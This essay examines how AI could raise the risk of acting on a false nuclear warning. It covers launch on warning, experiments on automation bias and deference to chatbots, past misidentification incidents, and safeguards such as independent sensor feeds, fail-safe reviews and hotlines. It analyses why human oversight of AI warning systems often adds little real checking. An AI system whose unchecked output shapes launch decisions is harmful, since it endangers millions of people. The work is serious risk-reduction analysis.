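AI affects the speed of the conventional fighting that might come before a nuclear attack more than the speed of the nuclear attack itself. It does not make ballistic missiles fly faster, and the Russian hypersonic and counterspace weapons that Nazir and Imtiaz blame for reducing response time would do so without AI. But if a nuclear-armed state came under conventional attack as fast as the Maven system suggested targets in Iran, it could lose radars and command posts within hours, and its leaders would have to judge quickly whether their nuclear forces were next.

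Whether a state must match its rival's speed depends on what it would lose by waiting. A state with submarines hidden at sea can retaliate later, so it has little reason to hurry. SIPRI warns that autonomous weapons could threaten the forces a state relies on for retaliation. If AI made submarines or mobile launchers easier to find, leaders who depended on them would have more reason to hurry, even though missiles would take as long to arrive as before.

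The side searching for launchers could also feel rushed. In an example from Chambers and colleagues, American intelligence learns that North Korea is about to move its nuclear-armed launchers out of their base. A strike would be much more likely to succeed before the launchers dispersed. Software that located launchers more often would create more of these brief opportunities to strike.

Planners could also use the minutes that AI saves for something other than the president's decision. In Blair's sequence, the last ICBMs leave at minute 27, just as the first Russian warheads may be arriving. If AI saved three minutes, planners could still give the president seven minutes and launch the missiles three minutes earlier, so that fewer were at risk. They could instead add a check or give the president the extra time. No public evidence shows which they would choose, and a written rule about who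 gets the time would matter more than the speed of the software.

### Where the deadline comes from

Some critics think the main problem is keeping launch on warning, not AI. The NTI timeline says the president has two or three minutes to decide because American policy is to be able to fire ICBMs before Russian missiles destroy them. The policy is much older than modern AI. The National Security Archive quotes a 1968 Strategic Air Command history that called "fire on warning" the best military answer to a Soviet submarine attack on ICBM bases. The Carter and Reagan administrations included the option in American war plans.

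Blair's sequence supports the critics. American submarines would begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when Russian warheads had already landed. A president who let the deadline at minute 17 pass could lose many ICBMs but could still retaliate if somebody with authority survived and could reach the submarines. Waiting would also test the warning. Marsh observed that if the predicted impact time passes without an explosion, there was probably no attack.

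Chambers and colleagues defend keeping the option. They cite the Cold War argument that an attacker might hit empty silos, and add that Russia would have to reckon with a president who had only minutes to think and might respond with hundreds of weapons. On this view, the short deadline helps deter an attack because it makes the American response harder to predict. If the United States gave up the option, adversaries and allies would know it was no longer available.

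Chambers and colleagues consider a massive launch in response to a nonexistent attack extremely unlikely. Officers recognized every false missile warning in the United States as false before it led to a presidential decision on nuclear use, and several administrations have had a policy of not relying on prompt launch. Chambers and colleagues worry more about misjudgments in a real war, such as a president acting too late because the information is not convincing enough.

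A weakness of this defense is that the option adds little to the deterrent effect of the submarines if a president would almost never use it. It adds more if Russia believes the president might use it, but that belief is most plausible in a severe crisis, when a false alarm is also most dangerous.

The critics' case has limits too. A president who intended to wait for impact could still feel rushed if the communications system seemed unlikely to survive, which is why Chambers and colleagues want that system strengthened. The weapons' location also matters. Barrett and colleagues modeled what would happen if the United States and Russia both kept their missile submarines so far away that the missiles took as long to arrive as ICBMs. With the same number of false alarms and the same launch policies, the median estimate of the annual chance of inadvertent war fell from 0.9 to 0.3 percent.

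## Stress and trust in the machine under time pressure

Decision stress is the strain people feel when a decision seems to demand more than they can manage, especially when a mistake would be terrible. It often accompanies a lack of time, but a leader with a whole day to decide can feel it too. People also react differently to the same deadline. If two officers each have three minutes to judge an alarm, the one who has handled hundreds of alarms may stay calm while the other panics.

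Information overload means having more information than a person can take in. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can occur without stress or overload, for example in an operator on a quiet night shift. The table shows how each condition tends to affect someone judging an alarm.

| Condition | Search for information | Options considered | Willingness to doubt an alarm |
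|---|---|---|---|
| Decision stress | Attention narrows to the most threatening signs | People may settle on one before looking at the rest | Lower if they already expect an attack |
| Lack of time | People check fewer sources | Fewer, and mostly familiar ones | They may have doubts but no chance to test them |
| Information overload | People skim and may miss the item that matters | Too many to compare properly | Contrary evidence is easy to overlook |
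| Automation bias | People stop looking once the machine has given an answer | Mainly those the machine offers | Lower if the machine supports the alarm |

The effect of stress on doubt is the hardest to predict. A frightened officer may see every sign as confirming an attack, but dread of starting a nuclear war by mistake could also make a leader reject a real alarm.

Shanahan warns that people are especially likely to trust machines too much in crises that combine little time, ambiguity and extreme stress. If he is right, human checking will be weakest when a false positive is most dangerous. Experiments support part of this claim.

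### Identifying aircraft with advice from AI

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. The pictures hid some of the identifying features. Participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The advice was right or wrong at random.

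Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed in the time allowed and in how obscured the picture was, so the result does not isolate the effect of time.

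Changing an answer is not always a mistake, since the advice may be right, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked at the mistakes separately. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were similar in age and education. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the others. Among only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the others, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

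Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it. They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure may be misleading. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, so there should have been about 524 trials with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. A cadet who gave the right answer and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

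The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right. The comparison group got 52 percent, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer. The adjusted estimates account for practice scores, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove military training made the difference. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is better evidence of good judgment. This information made almost no difference to the comparison group.

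A good track record can make people check a system less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Warning crews could therefore become less inclined to question alarms as sensor fusion improves.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested people on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly programmed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others.

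In the first experiment, with 359 people, those working alone got 46 percent of the puzzles right. People with access to the chatbot got 71 percent right when it was accurate and 32 percent when it was not. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and followed 80 percent of the wrong answers it gave them. Their confidence averaged 77 percent, compared with 65 percent for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender".

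The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. Participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers 72 percent of the time with the limit and 75 percent without it, which suggests that time pressure did not make them more obedient to AI. But they became much worse at correcting the chatbot. With the limit, participants who had consulted it rejected its wrong answer and found the right one only 6 percent of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than without it. More of them rejected the wrong answer but failed to find the right one. In a warning center, an officer might similarly suspect a false alarm but be unable to establish its cause before the deadline.

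The same experiment also provides evidence in favor of AI. When the chatbot was accurate, regular users got 71 percent of the puzzles right under time pressure. People without its help got 47 percent right with unlimited time and 33 percent with the time limit.

An adviser that is wrong more often than right can still improve the average result. In the first experiment, access to an accurate answer raised scores by about 25 percentage points, and access to a wrong one lowered them by about 14. At those rates, the chatbot would have helped overall if it had been right more than about 36 percent of the time. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) acknowledges that deferring to AI may be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people. But an average is a poor guide to nuclear warning, because thousands of correctly dismissed reflections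 would not make up for one false alarm that led to a launch.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others. The experiment combined the rewards with the feedback, so it does not show which mattered more.

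Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments did not know which of the AI's answers were wrong, and their confidence suggests that many believed the ones they accepted. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* is therefore mistaken in describing the work as showing that people rely on AI even when they know it is wrong.

### Experience and higher stakes

Time pressure increased reliance on AI in a small medical experiment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far 28 participants moved from their own estimates toward the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average rose modestly under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54. Participants with more clinical experience relied on the AI less. Moving toward the AI's estimate would have been sensible whenever it was the better one.

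The evidence on stakes is mixed. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people tended to defer to wrong AI advice more often when more depended on the decision. Those who took longer were better at rejecting wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. In contrast, participants in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) were more likely to override AI advice, and gave more correct answers, when they had money at stake.

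These studies are mainly evidence about limited time and moderate pressure. They are only weak evidence about the extreme stress in Shanahan's warning, when millions of lives depend on a decision. Money can encourage a participant to concentrate, but fear on that scale might make concentration impossible, and no ethical experiment could reproduce it.

Horowitz and Kahn defend testing the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that there is no obvious reason to expect them to do it differently. The cadets made less than half as many automation-bias errors as the public, which weakens this defense. Cadets also differ from warning officers, who work in teams, follow scripts and deal with real alarms every day. Those officers would probably catch more errors than the public, but no publicly available experiment has tested how many.

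Heads of state may be more like the lay participants, since they usually have no training in reading sensor data and little practice in nuclear decisions. But they hear a general's assessment instead of reading a chatbot's answer, so their automation bias might mean trusting a person who had trusted the machine. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

### Vincennes and Patriot

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport and flew toward it. The crew mistook the airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

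The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but the sailors had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. One of them also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport. Crew members then told the captain that the plane was descending toward the ship, as an attacking fighter might, although Aegis showed it climbing. Navy investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew read the data. Kahn and colleagues simplify these events when they write that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output.

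During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the crews relied on those classifications. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to both human and machine failures. The organization's habit of defaulting to automated settings made it easier for the software's errors to go uncorrected.

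The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Their battery also lacked part of its communications equipment, which limited their view of the surrounding airspace. Telling the crew to be more skeptical of the computer would have been of limited use because they had so little other information.

Always trusting the machine would have favored the correct altitude data on the *Vincennes*, but also the wrong classifications in Iraq. Always trusting people would have had the reverse problem. Petrov rightly overruled a computer in 1983, but the *Vincennes* crew misread theirs and saw an attack where there was none, so people are not always more cautious than machines. Three well-known accidents also cannot show which is more reliable in general, because there is no comparable public count of how often crews correctly followed or overruled their systems.

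In all three cases, a specific comparison could have exposed the false positive. The *Vincennes* crew could have checked the reported descent against the recorded altitude. Other radar operators might have recognized that the supposed missiles over Iraq were aircraft. Software could make such comparisons automatically and alert a crew when its spoken reports contradict its data. This is a good argument for using AI to catch human errors, provided that people can also verify its output.

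### Slovic and Lin's argument

Accurate information does not guarantee a good decision. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could help cause a nuclear war by worsening ordinary weaknesses in human judgment, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. It could do so without launching a weapon, recommending a strike or intending harm.

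The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin focus on "psychic numbing", the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. They also argue that immediate goals, such as saving troops or stopping an attack, can draw attention away from consequences that are harder to imagine, such as famine and the collapse of health care.

Their main evidence is an experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and chose between continuing it and ending it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. Each participant read about only one of two strikes. Of those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it, compared with 27.6 percent of those told it would kill 2 million.

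The researchers then showed participants both strikes together. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one of the two strikes rose to 40 percent, because the smaller one looked moderate by comparison. Slovic and Lin point out that none of the information was false. They conclude that more accurate AI cannot, by itself, ensure that a leader gives enough weight to the suffering the numbers represent.

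They argue that AI can now deliver warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can absorb them, and that some will be false or ambiguous. In a hypothetical exercise, an AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official interprets the ambiguous movement as possible preparation.

The experiment is good evidence that the choice of options affects support for nuclear use, but much weaker evidence about false warnings. Participants were considering a first strike in a conventional war, with no alarm to judge and no AI involved, and members of the public were not deciding as presidents. The claim that AI will make these weaknesses worse is therefore a forecast, though a reasonable one. During a false alarm, numbing might make retaliation seem less terrible, but it might also dull the fear that pushes a leader to act quickly.

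Some of their evidence suggests that better software might help a leader weigh the consequences of launching against those of waiting by always displaying them together. Seeing the two death tolls together greatly reduced support for the more destructive strike. But it also increased support for the smaller strike, so designers would need to test how each display affects people's choices.

### When a human in the loop is a real check

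Many governments have promised to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions. In a presentation to a Pugwash conference, Lin (2025) asked what the phrase means. Under any definition, the contribution of a human check can be measured by dividing the rate at which people accept correct outputs by the rate at which they accept wrong ones. The result is the likelihood ratio of their agreement. The table shows this ratio, calculated from Shaw and Nave's results for puzzles on which participants consulted the chatbot.

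| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no time limit | 92.7% | 79.8% | 1.16 |
| Second experiment, 30-second limit | 67.4% | 72.3% | 0.93 |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.60 |

The experiment does not establish that the true ratio under time pressure is below 1, and trained officers should do better than these participants. But a ratio close to 1 means that human approval adds almost no evidence that the machine is right. By comparison, an officer who confirmed 95 percent of real launches and only 5 percent of false alarms would have a ratio of 19.

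To get anywhere near 19, the officer needs information that does not come from the AI, such as the direct sensor feeds that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems shape a decision before the human is involved, by selecting the evidence and ranking the options. The officer also needs to know that AI was involved. Officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship after learning that a chatbot had contributed to the report.

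The procedure must then leave enough time to use that information. If comparing the sensor feeds takes two minutes and the officer has one, the officer can't finish the check. Earlier research discussed in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) suggests that people under time pressure tend to stick with whatever came first, either their own judgment or the AI's advice. Showing officers the sensor data before the AI's conclusion could therefore help them form their own judgment. It might also slow them down, since one experiment found that people under time pressure responded faster, with similar accuracy, when the AI's advice came first.

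Training has to include examples of the machine's mistakes, because real false alarms may be too rare to give officers practice in recognizing them. Training with simulated errors and immediate feedback would resemble Shaw and Nave's third experiment, in which people rejected wrong answers twice as often. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend teaching operators and commanders how these systems fail, and warn that repeated reliance on the systems could erode people's ability to make their own assessments. In March 2026, Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affected their users.

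The officer also needs the authority to reject the AI's conclusion or say that the evidence is insufficient. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know, and that paying them for accuracy only partly restores that willingness. An organization that punishes delay would reduce it further. The procedure also has to specify what happens when an officer is unsure, because the officer's doubt has no effect if the warning goes forward unchanged.

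Exercises need to test whether officers accept correct warnings as well as whether they catch mistakes, because an officer who dismissed every alarm would miss a real attack.

In the American system, no single person meets all of these conditions. Warning officers have the training and access to sensor data, but they cannot decide whether to launch. The president can, but has only minutes to think and no practical way to examine the sensor data. If the officers have relied on the fused picture, the president's approval adds legal authority but no new evidence that an attack is under way.

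## Safeguards against acting on a false picture

Someone has to catch a false warning before it reaches the president, or the president has to be able to wait before acting. Engineers, warning officers and governments can each do part of this, but a measure that stops one kind of error may be useless against another. For example, a backup computer might expose an error caused by a faulty chip, but officials might need a hotline to find out why a rival has dispersed its missiles.

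### Changes to the warning system

| Safeguard | Error it can expose | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate satellite and radar verdicts beside the fused estimate | Software that matches or weights the data wrongly | More for officers to read in a few minutes | A fault that affects both verdicts |
| A record of where each input came from | Copies that look like separate evidence, and stray test data | Agencies must share something about their sources | A false original |
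| A display of how far the sources disagree | One bad source hidden inside a combined score | Leaders get a range instead of a simple answer | Sources that are wrong in the same way |
| Calibration tests for each type of event | A model that is too confident | Years of recorded events | A type of event that nobody has recorded |
| Sensor feeds that bypass the AI | Faulty or altered fusion software | Extra equipment and trained crews | A faulty sensor, or a real launch whose purpose people misjudge |

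A system could record where evidence came from by giving each original observation a number that stays attached when software copies, translates or summarizes it. The fusion program would then count 20 reports with the same number as one piece of evidence. Intelligence agencies have good reason to hide their informants' identities, but the number does not have to reveal them. It only has to be the same whenever two reports come from the same informant.

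The recorded events limit how much confidence calibration tests can justify. Suppose a classifier detects 90 percent of missiles and has raised no false alarms in 300 harmless events. Its false positive rate could still be as high as 1 percent, so the tests support a likelihood ratio of no more than about 90, even if the model's score is 99.99 percent. Designers could cap the ratio at 90. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000, one report would then raise the odds of an attack to about 1 to 11,000, and two independent reports to about 1 to 120.

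The cap would not block a real warning in a crisis. If the prior odds of an attack were 1 to 1,000, the same two reports would make the odds about 8 to 1 in favor. A false warning would also get through if mistaken intelligence had raised the prior odds to that level.

Direct sensor feeds showed that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 were false. A warning path without AI could still use software, such as the rule-based programs that warning systems have relied on since the Cold War. Saltini writes that these programs perform well when their inputs are predictable but are unreliable in situations their rules do not cover. A neural network would probably fail in different situations, so the older software is a useful check on it.

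Designers could let either the AI system or the older software alert the crews, but require both to detect an attack before officers tell the president that it is confirmed. If an attack were so unusual that the older software failed to recognize it, officers would then report it to the president as unconfirmed.

In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a former official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, argues that the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with the risk from today's semi-automated system. He expects AI to speed up assessment by comparing sensor data with past launches and adding intelligence on an adversary's nuclear readiness.

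If Long is right, delay also carries a risk. In the earlier example, a better system reduced false alarms from one every ten years to one a century, so introducing it five years late would mean about 0.45 extra false alarms on average. But Long gives no measured false alarm rate for an AI system, and if readiness intelligence is added, a mistake in strategic warning could make a false sensor report more convincing.

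The military could test Long's claim by running the new software on live data while crews kept using the old system. This would reveal common errors within months, though rare ones could take decades to appear.

### Disclosure and exercises

When a chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo in spring 2026, officials did not learn that AI was involved until aircraft had taken off. Schuler notes that the Pentagon already had principles requiring its AI systems to be traceable, reliable and governable. Those principles did not stop the analyst's report from circulating as ordinary intelligence. A rule requiring every report to disclose any use of AI might have led officials to check this one sooner.

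Readers would soon stop noticing a label that said only "AI-assisted", because analysts will use AI in most reports. A useful disclosure would state what the AI did, which sources it used and whether a person had read them. For the ship, it might have read: "A chatbot identified the cargo. No analyst checked the original records." Writing this takes little time, but analysts may hide their use of AI if they expect colleagues to dismiss their work for it. They also may not know that AI shaped a report from another agency, in which case they could not disclose it.

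Unlike disclosure, exercises with false data can show whether officers would catch an error in a fused picture, if the exercises resemble real conditions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends testing AI systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. To be 95 percent confident that crews catch at least 95 percent of a particular kind of false picture, testers would need 59 exercises in a row without a miss. This would take a lot of crew time, but far less time than waiting for false alarms to occur in service.

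For the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025), more than 60 officials, technical experts and others considered four imaginary worlds with different levels of AI use, regulation and human oversight. Strategic warning was one of the functions they discussed. Discussion exercises like this can help officials find gaps in policy, but they do not measure how often a crew would believe a false alarm.

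Exercises can also cause the accidents they are meant to prevent. The 1979 alarm began when simulated attack data entered NORAD's live computers. Exercises therefore need equipment with no connection to the operational network, which is expensive because it has to match the real system closely.

### Independent reviews and a risk framework

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how to protect nuclear systems from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes that every nuclear-armed state conduct reviews that cover AI. She argues that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can test the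 technology adequately.

An independent team could follow a warning from the sensor to the president and look for problems that no single office is responsible for. It might find, for example, that the satellite and radar programs depend on the same update server. But the team would need access to some of a government's most closely guarded secrets, and the public might never learn what problems it found or whether anyone fixed them.

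A periodic review can also go out of date. The Pentagon wants new commercial models available every 30 days. If the military replaced a model at that pace, it would have done so 24 times by the time reviewers returned two years later. Reviewers could specify which changes require new tests before the software goes back into use.

People can also start using software for new tasks without changing it. In its report on AI and nuclear risks, the Federation of American Scientists recommends "firebreaks", which would prevent a support tool from moving into a more sensitive role without new tests, review and authorization. A program approved for sorting satellite photographs could not become a source of nuclear warning just because officers had found it useful. This addresses Shanahan's concern that AI could influence nuclear decisions without anyone deciding that it should.

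The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that the government develop a risk framework. Agencies would measure how often a model produces false content under realistic conditions, how much operators defer to it, and how the model and its operators respond to simulated attacks. The memo notes that public tests are not enough, because the relevant data may be highly classified. It also recommends adding AI specialists to the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body through which the Defense and Energy departments oversee the arsenal.

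STRATCOM would help write the framework and then lead its use, together with the Pentagon's AI office. STRATCOM knows the conditions crews work in, but it also wants the benefits of AI and would be judging its own equipment. The framework would therefore work better alongside independent reviews than in place of them.

### What promises of human control cover

Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but the wording of these promises differs more than summaries suggest. Saltini quotes the joint statement that Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024 and a working paper that France, Britain and the United States submitted for the 2020 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Federation of American Scientists memo quotes a statement of policy in the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025.

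| Commitment | Key words | What the words cover |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision to launch |
| US defense act | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the order |
| France, Britain and the United States | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | The information behind the decision, and carrying it out |

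Suppose fusion software wrongly matches a satellite detection to a radar track and reports an attack. A general who has seen only the fused picture briefs the president, who decides to launch, and human crews carry out the order. This sequence would satisfy both the Biden-Xi statement and the words quoted from the American act, although everyone involved relied on the same false picture.

The three-country paper covers more because it includes "informing" the decision. But like General Cotton's similar promise to the Senate, it does not specify what the humans must do, so the general's briefing might still comply with it. Saltini found similar language in a nonbinding document from a 2024 international summit on military AI and in the original version of a 2023 American declaration, from which the United States later removed it.

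Long's essay shows how much AI a president could use without giving up the decision. American presidents have a binder of reference material on nuclear options, known as the Black Book. Staff could put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases, then let software offer information the president seemed to want, and finally let it recommend options. Long considers each step potentially reasonable but urges considerable caution. A human would still make the decision after any of these steps, so a promise only to keep the decision in human hands would allow them all.

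A more useful commitment would be never to tell a leader that an attack is confirmed unless officers have checked it against sensor data that bypassed the AI. Other governments could not easily verify this, a problem Saltini also raises about promises that humans will have the final say. But verification matters less here than in a treaty limiting weapons, where a country might gain an advantage by secretly keeping extra missiles. A country that secretly skipped this check would increase its own risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

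In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The resolution covers more than the launch decision, but it does not bind any state, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

The United States and China have since discussed AI more widely. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. After talks in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries' leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Human involvement would also be a weak standard for nuclear warning, because an officer who forwarded a fused picture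 without checking it could count as involved.

Congress could set more precise rules. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027. The December 8 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which was still a bill, includes a pilot program on automated data security tools for AI systems. Such tools might help protect a model's training data from tampering, but an officer could not use them to determine whether a warning was true.

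### Launch notices

Advance notice of launches helps prevent countries from mistaking the purpose of a real rocket, an error that better sensors cannot correct. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow notify each other at least 24 hours before launching an ICBM or submarine-launched ballistic missile, and the notice includes the planned launch and impact areas. China has a notification agreement with Russia.

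The value of a notice depends on how many harmless launches governments announce. Suppose they give notice of 95 percent of them, and an attacker would send a false notice 5 percent of the time. A notice then divides the odds of an attack by 19, and a missing notice multiplies them by 19. If governments announced only half of their harmless launches, a missing notice would multiply the odds by 1.9. A lost message therefore becomes more alarming as governments announce more of their launches, so notices need automatic delivery to the warning crews and confirmation that they arrived. These measures might have prevented the Russian alarm of 1995.

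Sharing warning data would be a stronger safeguard. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a center in Moscow where their officers would exchange information on missile launches, but it never opened. At the center, a Russian officer who saw an apparent American launch could have asked an American colleague what the American sensors showed.

Sharing data could help an adversary work out which launches a country's sensors miss. Governments could reduce this risk by sharing only basic facts, such as the time and place of a launch, though even these would reveal that a satellite had detected it. An attacker could also send false data, so officers should treat a foreign report as a reason to check their own sensors, but not as a reason to cancel an alarm. Notices of tests reveal much less and do not reduce a country's ability to retaliate, so there is little reason to think they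 weaken deterrence.

### Hotlines

A hotline can help when one government does not understand what another is doing. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. If one side put its forces on alert by mistake, a similar message about those forces could keep the other side from doing the same. If Washington explained that its bombers had started their engines because of a computer fault, Moscow would have a harmless explanation to check.

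Details the other side can verify are more useful than a simple denial. If the caller says a rocket is carrying a scientific instrument and will land in a certain part of the ocean, radar crews can check whether its path matches.

A hotline also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the US secretary of defense after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. Even a successful call may take too long once missiles appear to be in flight, so hotlines are more useful for strategic warning, when leaders may have hours. AI-generated voices make it more important that both sides can authenticate a caller. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable placed more resilient crisis communications, such as a proposed system called CATALINK, at the opposite extreme from giving AI the authority to launch.

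Some officials might not want to admit over a hotline that their warning system had failed, because an enemy could take advantage of the failure. This concern is reasonable if the enemy is already looking for an opening. Their government could instead say that it was investigating a report and not raising its alert, without revealing which sensor had failed.

### Relying less on launch on warning

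A president who does not have to launch before impact can wait for an error to be discovered, even if nobody knows what kind of error it is. In the earlier example, hard false alarms last 21 minutes on average, and about 72 percent of them would remain unresolved after the seven minutes that Blair's sequence gives the president. If the president waited until after the predicted impact, the absence of explosions would reveal nearly all of them as false.

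In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of prompt launch in its plans while keeping the ability to do it. A government could follow the same approach by making waiting the default in its plans and holding exercises in which the correct decision is to wait. Critics of prompt launch want to give up the option entirely. Some also propose physical changes, such as storing warheads away from missiles, so that a launch would take hours or days to prepare.

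A serious objection to physical changes is that, in a crisis, each side might hurry to make its missiles ready again before the other did, and the preparations would look like the start of an attack. Changes to plans and training avoid this problem because they leave the missiles as they are. But an adversary that fears a sudden launch cannot see such changes, so they do little to reassure it.

Chambers and colleagues are among those who object that giving up the option to launch on warning would weaken deterrence. As long as American submarines can hide at sea and receive orders, the loss of deterrence is probably small compared with the danger of launching on a false positive. The objection would be stronger if AI made submarines much easier to find. China's leaders may already find it persuasive because their nuclear force is smaller.

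Experts at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable said that slower decisions also leave time for diplomacy. They warned that faster systems that leave less time for judgment, communication and correction can make institutions more brittle. The federation concluded that preserving the option of restraint is itself a policy goal.

Waiting for impact before retaliating protects against a false report of missiles in flight, but it would not stop a leader from striking first because of false intelligence. Protecting against that mistake depends on tracing the intelligence to its original sources and communicating with the other government before either side launches.
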